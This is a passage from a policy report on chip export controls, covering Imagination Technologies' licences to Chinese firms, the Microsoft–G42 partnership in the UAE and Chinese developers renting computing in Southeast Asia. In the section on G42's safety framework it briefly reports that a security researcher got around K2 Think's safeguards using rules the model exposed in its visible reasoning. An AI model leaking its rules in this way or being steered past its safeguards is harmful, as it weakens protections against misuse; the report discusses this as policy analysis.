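Former insiders also told the Guardian that the licences included "knowledge transfer" programmes. Computing's *UK chip designer denies accusations of AI technology transfers to China*, which draws on the Guardian's report, refers to two whistleblowers and names only Moore Threads and Biren as the customers. The whistleblowers thought the programmes were broad enough for the two companies' specialists to reproduce all of Imagination's technology. The outlets do not identify their sources, and the former employee who spoke to UK-China Transparency may be one of the Guardian's whistleblowers, so the accounts may not be independent.

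Black told MPs in May 2020 how a licence can turn into a transfer, though he said he was describing the industry and not Imagination. The customer first buys an ordinary licence. It then asks for help with the source code, for a separate fee, and after that for training, under a third contract. Later, some of the supplier's key engineers may go to work for the customer. Each step can look acceptable on its own, so Black thought managers had to judge what the customer was trying to achieve.

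Bingham told the same hearing, as reassurance, that copying Imagination's technology from its licensed designs was "very, very difficult" and that he knew of no company that had succeeded. But if customers cannot learn how to design a graphics processor from the licensed designs alone, training from Imagination's engineers is much more useful to them.

### Imagination's denial

Imagination has answered the allegations at least three times. It told UK-China Transparency that architectural licences are "entirely normal in the semiconductor industry". It said that it supplies its technology by delivering a package of materials, which varies with the customer and the intended use, and granting the right to use them in chips that the customer designs, makes and sells. It said customers need training to design chips with the technology and, where relevant, to adapt it, but "for their permitted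 use only". Imagination denied transferring its assets to anyone in China or passing proprietary know-how to its licensees. It argued that sharing all its experience would make no strategic sense, because customers could then design graphics processors without Imagination.

Imagination told the Guardian that neither it nor its owners had ever considered or carried out a transaction intended to let China, or any other state, use or direct its technology for state or military purposes. It also described the arrangements as limited in scope. It told the BBC that its technology is not used in military products and that it has always complied with the export and trade laws that apply to its licensing.

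The two sides agree that the licences existed, and Imagination does not deny that it trained customers. They disagree about how far the training went. The statement about military purposes concerns what Imagination intended, so it could be true even if the Chinese engineers learned a great deal. The strategic argument is somewhat convincing, because a company that depends on licence fees has good reason not to train its customers to do without it. The argument is less convincing if the owners wanted something other than fees, as Black alleges.

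No public ruling has settled the question. The BBC reports as fact that Imagination's technology went to China after Black left, but does not say how much the company's engineers taught. The parliamentary hearings of 2020 and 2026 produced testimony but no committee finding about the licences. UK-China Transparency asked the tribunal for documents from Black's case, but the judge refused, and in May 2026 declined to reconsider. She explained in the Employment Tribunals' *Dr Ron Black v Imagination Technologies Group Limited Others 3307544.2020 Reconsideration Judgment* (2026) that the group wanted the documents for its research on the Chinese government and had not shown how releasing them would serve open justice.

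### Did export controls cause the deals?

According to UK-China Transparency's source, the transfers began in 2020. The first broad US chip controls came in October 2022, and BIS put Moore Threads and Biren on its Entity List in October 2023. Neither measure can have caused deals made before it.

Imagination also had no finished chips to sell, so export controls could not have pushed it from direct exports into licensing. If the insiders are right, the company changed how much training it provided with its licences.

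Imagination had a commercial reason to offer more. Bingham told the Foreign Affairs Committee that Apple's departure had cost the company about half its revenue for a time. Black later renewed the relationship with Apple, but Imagination was still losing money in May 2020. In a factsheet for MPs, Bingham, Kao and Kuo (2020) put its 2019 research spending at $73 million, or 84 per cent of revenue, which implies revenue of about $87 million. Canyon Bridge had lent it another $50 million without interest.

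Bingham said that growth in China was one of the owners' main reasons for buying Imagination in 2017, and that the Chinese investors had helped with introductions. In 2020 about 80 per cent of revenue still came from the West. By early 2025, Imagination's chief revenue officer described sales as split fairly evenly between the United States, China and everywhere else, Peddie reports in *Imagination's Chinese partners now running DeepSeek*. Black's account suggests that China Reform also wanted the knowledge for its own sake. If so, the transfers might have happened without export controls, although no published document links China Reform to the terms of the three licences.

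Fear of future controls is a third possible cause. In May 2019 BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, and other Chinese companies could see that they might lose access to American technology too. A British supplier would have looked safer than an American one. John Rayfield, Imagination's chief technology officer, told MPs in 2020 that Britain could appeal to chip customers as "a more independent place in the world". He was explaining why he had thought Imagination could sell everywhere, not why any Chinese company had signed a licence. Neither Moore Threads nor Biren is known to have given the Huawei listing as its reason for signing one.

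The best-documented causes are lost revenue and the owners' plans for China, both of which predate the Huawei listing. The listing may have made Chinese designers willing to pay more for non-American know-how.

Bingham said in 2020 that Imagination's licences were for personal devices such as phones and tablets and that, with one small exception, they had not needed export control approval. Aline Doussin, a trade lawyer who gave evidence alongside Black in 2026, told MPs that British rules would not necessarily cover what US law calls deemed exports. A British company could therefore have taught Chinese engineers things that an American company would have needed an export licence to teach.

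### What the licensees' chips can do

If Imagination's training passed on a great deal of skill, its customers' later products might show it. Innosilicon has the clearest link to Imagination, because it acknowledges using the company's designs. Peddie estimates that Innosilicon's Fantasy II graphics card performs about 40 trillion AI operations per second. If those are 8-bit operations, the card's total processing performance is about 320, one fifteenth of the 4,800 threshold for the strictest class of US controls. Peddie thinks the card should be able to run the smaller versions of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Training a leading model would take far more performance than the card has.

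Moore Threads has reportedly run DeepSeek models on its own GPUs. Peddie believes the company works with Imagination but notes that Imagination is reluctant to name all its Chinese customers. In early 2025, he doubted that Chinese companies were selling many GPUs of their own design. The decision to put Moore Threads and Biren on the Entity List suggests that US officials expected more from them, since BIS would have had little reason to restrict companies whose chips could never matter.

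Even a very good chip from either company would be weak evidence that Imagination taught its designers much. Tom's Hardware notes a widespread belief that the founding teams came from AMD and Nvidia, so they would have brought years of experience. A weak chip would not show that the teaching failed either, because even a good design needs a capable factory and years of software work to perform well. The published performance figures are therefore consistent with Imagination having taught its customers either a lot or a little.

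### Limits on use after the listing

Imagination's reference to "permitted use" implies that its licences restrict what customers may do with the technology, but the company has not published those terms. In its statements, it mentions limits only on the use of its designs. It does not mention inspecting customers' work, testing the AI models that the chips would run, or preventing misuse of those models.

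Tom's Hardware reports that the Entity List prevents Imagination from supplying the listed Chinese companies. It includes Innosilicon among them, although Computing names only Moore Threads and Biren. Legally, the list covers a British design only if the design falls under US jurisdiction. Whether or not the law requires the cutoff, a supplier that has stopped supplying a customer can no longer respond to a breach of contract by withholding updates or support. It could still sue, but it would have to discover the breach and win a judgment that a Chinese court would enforce.

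Computing argues that the terms hardly matter, because a 2017 Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with the intelligence services. The law would make a ban on military use hard to rely on, but it is not evidence that a licensee broke one. The concrete claims of military links are indirect. UK-China Transparency found that an executive director of Moore Threads is also a director of another GPU company, which has supplied a major Chinese arms manufacturer. It did not show that the products supplied contained Imagination's technology.

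## Microsoft, G42 and the Gulf partnerships

Buyers in the Gulf mostly wanted finished chips in very large numbers and could pay for them, whereas the Chinese companies that dealt with AMD and Imagination wanted to learn how to design chips. From October 2023, the Gulf buyers needed Washington's permission. G42, an AI and cloud computing group in Abu Dhabi, went further than any other company in the region to earn it, first by dropping Chinese suppliers and then by bringing in Microsoft as a shareholder.

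### How the Gulf came under the chip controls

In October 2023 BIS extended the export licence requirement for advanced chips beyond China and Macau to many other countries. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) names the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain, Oman, Egypt and Vietnam among them. BIS had seen Chinese organisations use third countries to obtain or divert restricted items, and it wanted to stop this.

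BIS applied the license requirement to groups of countries that it already treated with caution for other reasons, rather than assessing each Gulf state afresh. JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* explains that the UAE was covered because it was in Country Group D:4, a list drawn up over missile technology. The UAE was under no arms embargo and officials could approve sales to it, but they now had to decide whether they trusted the buyer.

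The UAE's national security adviser oversees G42, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). The company had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies. In January 2024, the chairman of the US House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting G42.

G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had already told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company could not work with both the Americans and the Chinese, and that it had to phase out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners. Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42* adds that G42 was also selling its investments in China, in response to US concerns about access to American technology. This is unusually direct evidence that American pressure, backed by control over chips, changed a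 company's behaviour, but it does not explain why Microsoft bought a stake in G42.

### What Microsoft bought and what G42 promised

Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, would join G42's board, and the two companies would support a $1 billion fund for developers, according to G42 and Microsoft's *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in Abu Dhabi's G42 to Accelerate AI Development* (2024). G42 agreed to run its AI services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

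Microsoft had an ordinary commercial reason for the deal. According to the business newsletter EnterpriseAM, Smith told Bloomberg that in some markets no American technology company had a real data centre presence, and that working with G42 could bring cloud services and AI to poorer countries "probably a decade faster". G42 had capital, government backing and contacts in those markets. An American company might have wanted such a partner even without export controls on chips.

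Even with a stake in G42, Microsoft still needed an export licence to send advanced chips to its own data centres in the UAE. But the deal could make officials more willing to approve shipments, because it put an American company inside a business that Washington distrusted. Lim (2024) reports in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* that the White House also liked the deal because it displaced Huawei.

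The companies set out G42's obligations in what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The name is a little misleading, because Microsoft (2024) described it as an agreement between the two companies, developed in close consultation with their governments. Each company gave assurances to its own government. The companies have not published the agreement's text, so the table combines Microsoft's announcement with what Smith and other Microsoft executives told Reuters in May 2024.

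| Subject | What the companies disclosed | What they have not published |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | G42 must establish who is using Microsoft's technology and must not let Chinese companies train AI models with it | How G42 checks who owns a customer |
| Physical security | Microsoft was considering a separate area with restricted entry for chips and model weights, a "vault within a vault" | The standard the companies adopted, and who may inspect |
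| Responsible AI | Both companies will follow US and international laws and apply "world-class best practices" | Which tests, safeguards or limits on release this means |
| Enforcement | Microsoft can seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London | The size of the penalties, and whether a government can insist on them |

Microsoft used the most specific of these terms, the ban on training by Chinese companies, to close the rental gap that BIS left open until November 2026. London arbitration means Microsoft would not have to sue G42 in the UAE, whose national security adviser oversees the company. Smith said Microsoft could pursue G42's assets in other countries.

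The security terms also anticipated the export of model weights, which Smith told Reuters might be included in a second phase of the deal. He gave no date. There was no practical way to keep weights encrypted while a chip was using them, which led to the idea of an inner vault. Neither company has announced that G42 received the weights of a leading closed model.

### Export licences for Microsoft, G42 and Humain

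Smith reported in November 2025 that the Biden administration had licensed Microsoft to ship the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s to the UAE, as a mix of A100, H100 and H200 chips, and that the Trump administration had approved the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s in September 2025, as Nvidia's newer GB300s. These figures measure computing power. The number of physical chips was smaller, because one GB300 does the work of many A100s.

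G42 itself waited longer. When Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments agreed to cooperate on AI and announced a large campus of data centres. Reuters reported that a draft of the agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies building data centres there. If the final terms kept that division, American companies would own most of the computing power in the UAE.

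On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. It gave the same permission to Humain, an AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund had set up six months earlier. Both approvals came with strict security and reporting conditions, which the department did not publish in full. Humain also had American partners. On the same day, Elon Musk's xAI announced plans for a 500-megawatt data centre with it in Saudi Arabia.

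According to Il Denaro's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA*, Xiao said in January 2026 that the conditions included safeguards against diversion of the chips and unauthorised remote access, and that G42 had already put these in place. The first shipment would consist mainly of chips from Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras, another American chipmaker.

A month later, G42 announced that it intended to do more. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that G42 would use cryptographic tracking, check end users, and build a shared system that would let American officials see that nobody was misusing its chips. Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, quotes him calling it a potential model for other large companies "on a voluntary basis". Helberg promised "total transparency", but G42 announced only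 an "intent to develop and implement" the framework, which was still a plan in February 2026.

In these purchases, Nvidia still exported finished chips directly, but the control added conditions to the sale and favored buyers with an American partner or a record of satisfying American officials. Microsoft got its chips before G42, the UAE's national champion, even though G42 had more money to spend in the UAE than almost any foreign company.

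### Stargate UAE

The campus announced during Trump's visit is meant to draw 5 gigawatts of electricity, the output of about five large nuclear reactors. Stargate UAE was originally planned as a 1-gigawatt part of the campus that G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate, but newspapers now often use the name for the whole campus. Khazna Data Centres, a unit of G42, is developing it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, according to Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026).

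*Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said in January 2026 that the data centre would cost more than $30 billion, about 50% more than the spring 2025 estimate. Microsoft's separate commitments in the UAE total $15.2 billion from 2023 to the end of 2029, including its investment in G42.

Estimates of the opening date have varied. In January Xiao expected the first chips within two months and the first 200 megawatts before the third quarter of 2026, with another 200 to 500 megawatts every quarter after that. On 9 May the UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said that the first batch of chips had arrived and that the first 200 megawatts would come online "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). In June the newspaper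 said the first phase would be completed in the third quarter. Officials cited in Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) promised a first phase of 500 megawatts, but only by the end of the year.

The two sizes may refer to different stages. Even so, the expected completion date was now later than Xiao had hoped. On 4 November EnterpriseAM described G42 as still preparing for its large construction project and did not mention any part of the campus being open. By late 2026 the UAE appears to have had the chips and a large building site, but most of the promised computing power was not yet available.

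OpenAI was meanwhile selling access to its models in the United Arab Emirates through a local partnership. On 2 November 2026 it announced a multi-year agreement with G42 and ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company. ADNOC plans to use OpenAI's software to coordinate oil production and sales. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that ADNOC's experts will keep control of key decisions. Nothing in the announcement indicated that OpenAI would hand over the models themselves.

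### The list of approved companies

In July 2026 BIS gave the UAE much more favorable treatment under its export rules. It removed the country from the missile-technology list and a similar one for chemical and biological weapons, and added it to Country Group A:5, which otherwise contains close allies. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS cited reasons including Emirati help during that year's war with Iran, more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States, and the UAE's own trade controls.

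Countries in group A:5 can normally import advanced AI chips without an export licence, but BIS kept the licence requirement for the UAE unless everyone who receives and uses the chips is on an approved list. *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, finds that the gap between the announced policy and the legal text is widest for advanced computing.

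The November 2026 rule on remote access, which mainly targets Chinese use of data centres abroad, kept this arrangement. Holland & Knight count the UAE requirement as new, while A&O Shearman trace it to the July rule. In July, BIS had relied partly on an older worldwide requirement that it enforced only in some countries. The November rule abolished that requirement and named the UAE expressly, which changed the legal basis but made little difference to exporters. BIS also adopted a presumption that it would approve applications for the UAE.

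| Who receives and uses the chips | Export licence needed? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No | Does not cover state-owned companies or contractors |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No | No expiry date |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No | Approval ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS renews it |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
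| Other companies in the UAE without a Chinese parent | Yes | BIS presumes approval |

The value of an approved partner depends on how readily BIS grants licenses. If BIS refused most applications, a company outside the list could hardly get chips at all, and Microsoft or G42 could charge a great deal for working with it. With a presumption of approval, the company can probably get the chips itself if it is prepared to wait, so an approved partner spares it delay, paperwork and the risk of an unexpected refusal. Those benefits can still be valuable. Six months passed between Trump's visit and G42's first large approval, and about six more before the UAE announced that chips had arrived, while a new generation of chips appears every year or so.

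The exemption covers a shipment only if the final recipient and all end users are on the list of approved companies, but the buyer and any middleman need not be. An investor such as MGX could therefore pay for chips that Microsoft installs and runs. This favours partnerships in which local investors finance hardware that an approved company operates. Smaller companies can rent computing capacity from the approved company's data centre, though the November limits on serving Chinese companies still apply.

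More companies can join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on a request, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. If many companies join, or if ordinary export licences are granted quickly, the advantage of an approved partner will shrink further.

The list requires G42 and Core42 to apply again to keep their status if they do not "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. BIS did not define the phrase. In EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), export control specialists said they had never seen such a condition. They could not tell whether registering in a US state would be enough, whether G42 would have to sell a majority of its shares, or whether it could place only its most sensitive business under American control. Bloomberg had reported in September that G42 was holding exploratory talks about a majority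 sale. G42 said only that it already had substantial ties to the United States and would comply with all requirements.

The specialists offered three explanations. The deadline may give Washington a way out if chips start reaching China, or something to bargain with in wider economic talks. The administration may also want a stake in G42, as it took one in Intel. Whatever the intention, ownership matters more than location under this control. For the same chips in the same building in Abu Dhabi, only an American owner has permanent approval. This gives American companies a clear reason to invest there.

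G42 would lose part of its sales pitch if it took American status. It offers governments "sovereign AI", computing that stays under their own legal and political control. US law lets American investigators with a warrant obtain data that American companies hold abroad. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American status would "fatally compromise" the offer.

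### G42's safety framework

Almost all of these conditions concern who can access the chips. When BIS considers a company for the approved list, it weighs US national security and foreign policy, including the company's ability to comply and its record. The July rule does not cover whether the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities or how it responds to bad results. The 2024 investment came with a promise of "world-leading standards in AI safety and security", but the partnership has since produced much public detail only about security.

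G42 published its most detailed safety promises in February 2025, in its *Frontier AI Safety Framework*. The company drew up its first list of dangerous capabilities with advice from METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, and SaferAI, a French group that assesses how developers manage risk. The two capabilities on the list are help with biological threats and offensive cyber operations.

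Under the framework, G42 undertakes to evaluate its models for these capabilities. If a model reaches a threshold, it must have matching levels of protection against misuse by customers and against theft. G42 must restrict deployment if it cannot provide the required protection against misuse, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot provide the required protection against theft. An internal board that includes the general counsel and the heads of responsible AI and technology risk oversees the process.

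If a G42 model scores lower on relevant public tests than an outside model that evaluators have already found to be clearly below the threshold, G42 may presume that its own model is below it too. This is a sensible way to avoid expensive testing of models that are far behind the leaders, but it depends heavily on the public tests measuring the right skills. A model specialised in biology could score poorly on general tests and still be useful to someone planning harm.

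Like G42, Microsoft and OpenAI use thresholds and mandatory safeguards, but their 2025 frameworks cover more risks. Microsoft's also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that can act with a high degree of autonomy. OpenAI's includes chemical weapons and models that can speed up AI research. G42 left all of these off its first list. These omissions matter less while G42's own models are well behind its partners'.

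A pledge made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 explains the resemblance better than the partnership does. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind, including G42, Microsoft, OpenAI and Zhipu, a Chinese developer that BIS later put on the Entity List. G42 signed a month after Microsoft's investment, and Microsoft may have encouraged it to, but neither has said so.

There is little evidence that G42 has applied the framework. The UAE's best-known models are Jais, an Arabic and English model from G42's companies, and K2 Think, which the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence developed with G42's support. The first version of Jais came out in 2023, before the framework existed. K2 Think was released with open weights in September 2025. Its technical report included tests of how well it refused dangerous requests and resisted attempts to get around its safeguards.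 Within hours of the model's release, Alex Polyakov of the security company Adversa AI reported that he had got around the safeguards by using rules that the model revealed in its visible reasoning.

Those tests measure whether a model refuses, while G42's thresholds concern what it could do if it did not. This difference matters especially with open weights, since users can remove the refusals. Neither G42 nor the university is known to have published an assessment of Jais or K2 Think against the framework's thresholds. G42's framework may not bind the university. Both models were probably weak enough for G42 to use the shortcut, in which case publishing a short statement of the comparison would have taken it very little effort.

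The developer's own framework matters more for the OpenAI models that customers use through the partnership, because OpenAI keeps the weights and can change the safeguards or cut off a customer wherever the servers are. But if G42 trains a model on its own chips, American officials may know where those chips are and who is using them without knowing whether anyone tested the model before releasing it.

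### Leverage, diversion and private enforcement

Supporters of the partnerships think they give Washington leverage over the UAE that refusing to sell would not. G42 needs new chips every few years, as well as software and repairs, and its approval now has an end date. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it might downgrade countries that tolerate evasion of its rules. G42's break with its Chinese suppliers suggests that such pressure can work.

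Critics can reply that the UAE has leverage over the United States too. EnterpriseAM points out that the UAE has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, both shareholders in G42, have influence in Washington and a reason to keep G42 supplied with chips. The more American companies build in Abu Dhabi, the more they stand to lose if BIS carries out its threat. Chips already installed would also keep working for years.

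The argument about displacing China is strongest for hardware. If American companies had not supplied the Gulf, Huawei would have had a wealthy customer and a base for selling to Africa and Asia. Al Otaiba now says that the UAE is "all in on American tech" and is "not hedging". But Huawei may not have been able to supply enough chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most of which would go to customers in China. The figure in the UAE's draft agreement was 500,000 a year. Supporters can reasonably answer that Huawei's output will grow and that data centres outlast any one year's shortage, though this answer depends on a prediction.

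Removing Huawei's hardware did not remove Chinese technology from the UAE's models. The first version of K2 Think was built on Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Using Qwen2.5 involved no Chinese equipment and broke no US rule.

Critics mainly fear diversion. The UAE is a trading hub, and someone could reship chips to China or rent them to a Chinese company operating under a local name. Helberg testified in response that the UAE had worked to address American concerns about particular transactions, and that most US partners, even Canada, raised similar worries. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the country. Theft from a large, closely watched campus would be hard to hide because a missing rack is easy to notice. Remote use is harder to police because no chips leave the building.

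Checks on customers are therefore crucial, and under the 2024 agreement private companies do most of them. Microsoft has a strong interest in keeping Washington's trust, but it also owns part of G42, has billions of dollars invested in the UAE and earns money from the customers it would have to turn away. The US government added its own conditions in 2025, and a company that breaks export rules faces penalties well beyond a contract dispute. But the July rule exempted G42 and the eight American companies from having to seek approval in advance. BIS expected the whole package of changes to eliminate about 50 export licence applications a year, which means officials would no longer examine those transactions beforehand.

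Verification could make up for some of that. Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, argued in July that the UAE's higher export status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). If it works, G42's planned tracking system would give American officials more continuous information than a form filled in before shipment. Someone outside G42 would still need to test it, and G42's promise to build it was voluntary and came with no published audit or stated penalty for failing to do so. Tracking can confirm where a chip is, but it cannot by itself establish who is behind a customer account or what model that customer is training.

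The war with Iran has also made the UAE's own security a concern, because the guards, locked rooms and customer checks that protect chips from theft do little against missiles. In May 2026 Al Otaiba said the country was reviewing its data centres and would "close the gaps that were exposed".

Some critics doubt that security decided who was trusted. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July rule's promise to look favourably on MGX and called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about it. MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company linked to Trump's family to make a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). BIS justified the rule by citing the UAE's military cooperation, investment and export controls. The rule's one sentence about MGX does not explain why the company deserved special mention, and BIS has published no assessment of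 MGX's security. However, the link to Trump's family does not prove that the payment influenced the rule.

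## Chinese AI developers and rented computing in Southeast Asia

G42 needed about two years to get permission to buy American chips in its own name. Chinese AI developers had almost no chance of getting permission to buy the most advanced chips, even through a subsidiary in Singapore. Many rented computing abroad instead, especially in Southeast Asia, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

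Import figures fit that account. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank among the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest, while demand in China fell. The figures alone do not measure renting, because American cloud companies such as Oracle were also building data centres in Malaysia and smugglers bought some of the chips.

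### Who owned the chips, and why renting was generally lawful

In a typical arrangement, a cloud company outside China bought servers containing Nvidia chips, installed them in a data centre and rented the capacity to a Chinese developer, while retaining ownership of the chips. The developer's engineers sent data and code over a network and received a trained model, which the developer kept after the rental ended.

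Until November 2026, sending the chips to Malaysia usually required no export licence, and the tenant never received a controlled item. The October 2023 rules did restrict exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but BIS had not said that this restriction covered renting. An Nvidia spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that the rules "by design" allowed companies to build and run clouds outside controlled countries.

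BIS now says that renting computing was always more restricted than the industry believed. In the preamble to its November 2026 rule, it wrote that the 2023 restriction had always applied if a Chinese company was the direct or indirect purchaser, or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing. Holland & Knight note that BIS advised companies in violation to report themselves. The National Law Review article treats BIS's interpretation as a retroactive prohibition.

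BIS's earlier conduct makes its reading hard to accept in full. It had advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote access. Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the statutory authority for every part of the November rule.

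### ByteDance and its landlords

ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, began renting servers with H100 chips in Malaysia in February 2025. It rented them from Aolani Cloud, which a group of investors including the Singapore venture capital firm K3 Ventures had set up in late 2023, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Aolani's holding company is in the Cayman Islands.

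On 12 March 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the arrangements, reported a much larger plan: ByteDance was working with Aolani to install about 500 racks in Malaysia with roughly 36,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 chips. The hardware would cost about $2.5 billion, although Aolani was then operating only about $100 million worth. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* adds that Aolani would own and run the cluster, but that it was unclear who was paying for it. ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

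Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Straits Times' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. Aolani said that it complied with all export controls and that its customers neither own the chips nor have claims over them. That may not be enough to make the arrangement legal if BIS's reading of the 2023 rule is right. Its legality would also depend on who paid for the hardware and how much of each data centre ByteDance used, neither of which is public.

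It is also unclear how much of the plan went ahead. In September 2026 Aolani announced an agreement with Nvidia to install 22,000 more chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, which would bring its total to over 48,000, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Aolani Collaborates With NVIDIA to Expand AI Factory Infrastructure Across Southeast Asia* (2026). That leaves about 26,000 for all its other sites, fewer than the 36,000 reported for ByteDance alone. The plan may have shrunk, or the new chips may include some of ByteDance's. The agreement includes revenue sharing and credit support, so it is closer to a local partnership than to an ordinary chip sale.

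ByteDance also rented computing outside Asia. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring, used more than 2,000 B200s at a data centre in Norway run by the British company Nscale. Spring accounted for 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for a US stock market listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

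ByteDance would probably have rented some computing abroad even without export controls, since it earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. But it reportedly wanted the Malaysian cluster for research and development as well as for foreign customers, and it could not have bought B200s for its own data centres in China. Washington kept the Blackwell ban even when it again allowed sales of the older H200. ByteDance's use of Blackwell chips for research is therefore good evidence of developer substitution, although the company has not said how much of the computing goes to research and how much to serving users.

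### Megaspeed

The second well-known case, Megaspeed, involves suspected diversion as well as renting. According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Megaspeed began in Singapore in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. It bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips and supplied them to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, which may have served Chinese companies remotely. That was not necessarily illegal, but it could have been if Megaspeed was acting for a Chinese company.

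US officials visited a data centre belonging to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in September 2024 and found some of the Nvidia chips still in their boxes. They suspected the chips might be bound for China but had no firm proof, according to 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, a Taiwanese summary of New York Times reporting. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of smuggling and had confirmed that Megaspeed was headquartered in Singapore and had no Chinese shareholders. Megaspeed said it fully complied with US rules.

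The US government published its own account only in November 2026. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) gives the sequence:

- In 2024 the Commerce Department opened an investigation into possible export control violations.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.
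- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that no charges had been announced against Megaspeed or Huang. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. They were still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

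On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced chips (The Straits Times, *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*). BIS did not need to find that they had diverted any chips to list them.

One of the seven was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Apex lent money to Megaspeed through Speedmatrix in 2024, and that Speedmatrix pledged its entire business as collateral. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.1 billion at the end of that year. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would challenge the listing. The loan does not show that Alibaba used the chips,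 but it does show that checking who owns a computing provider is not enough, because a lender can have a claim on all of the provider's servers without owning any shares.

According to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former White House export control official, argued that the listing would have little effect because BIS left out a provision extending it to foreign-made products. His argument may be overstated for the most advanced chips, because BIS kept a separate worldwide rule that brings many foreign-made AI chips under US jurisdiction (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

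### From guidance to the November 2026 rule

The US government had been considering restrictions on the region for more than a year. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. By July, the Commerce Department had drafted controls on chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, mainly to stop smuggling, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*.

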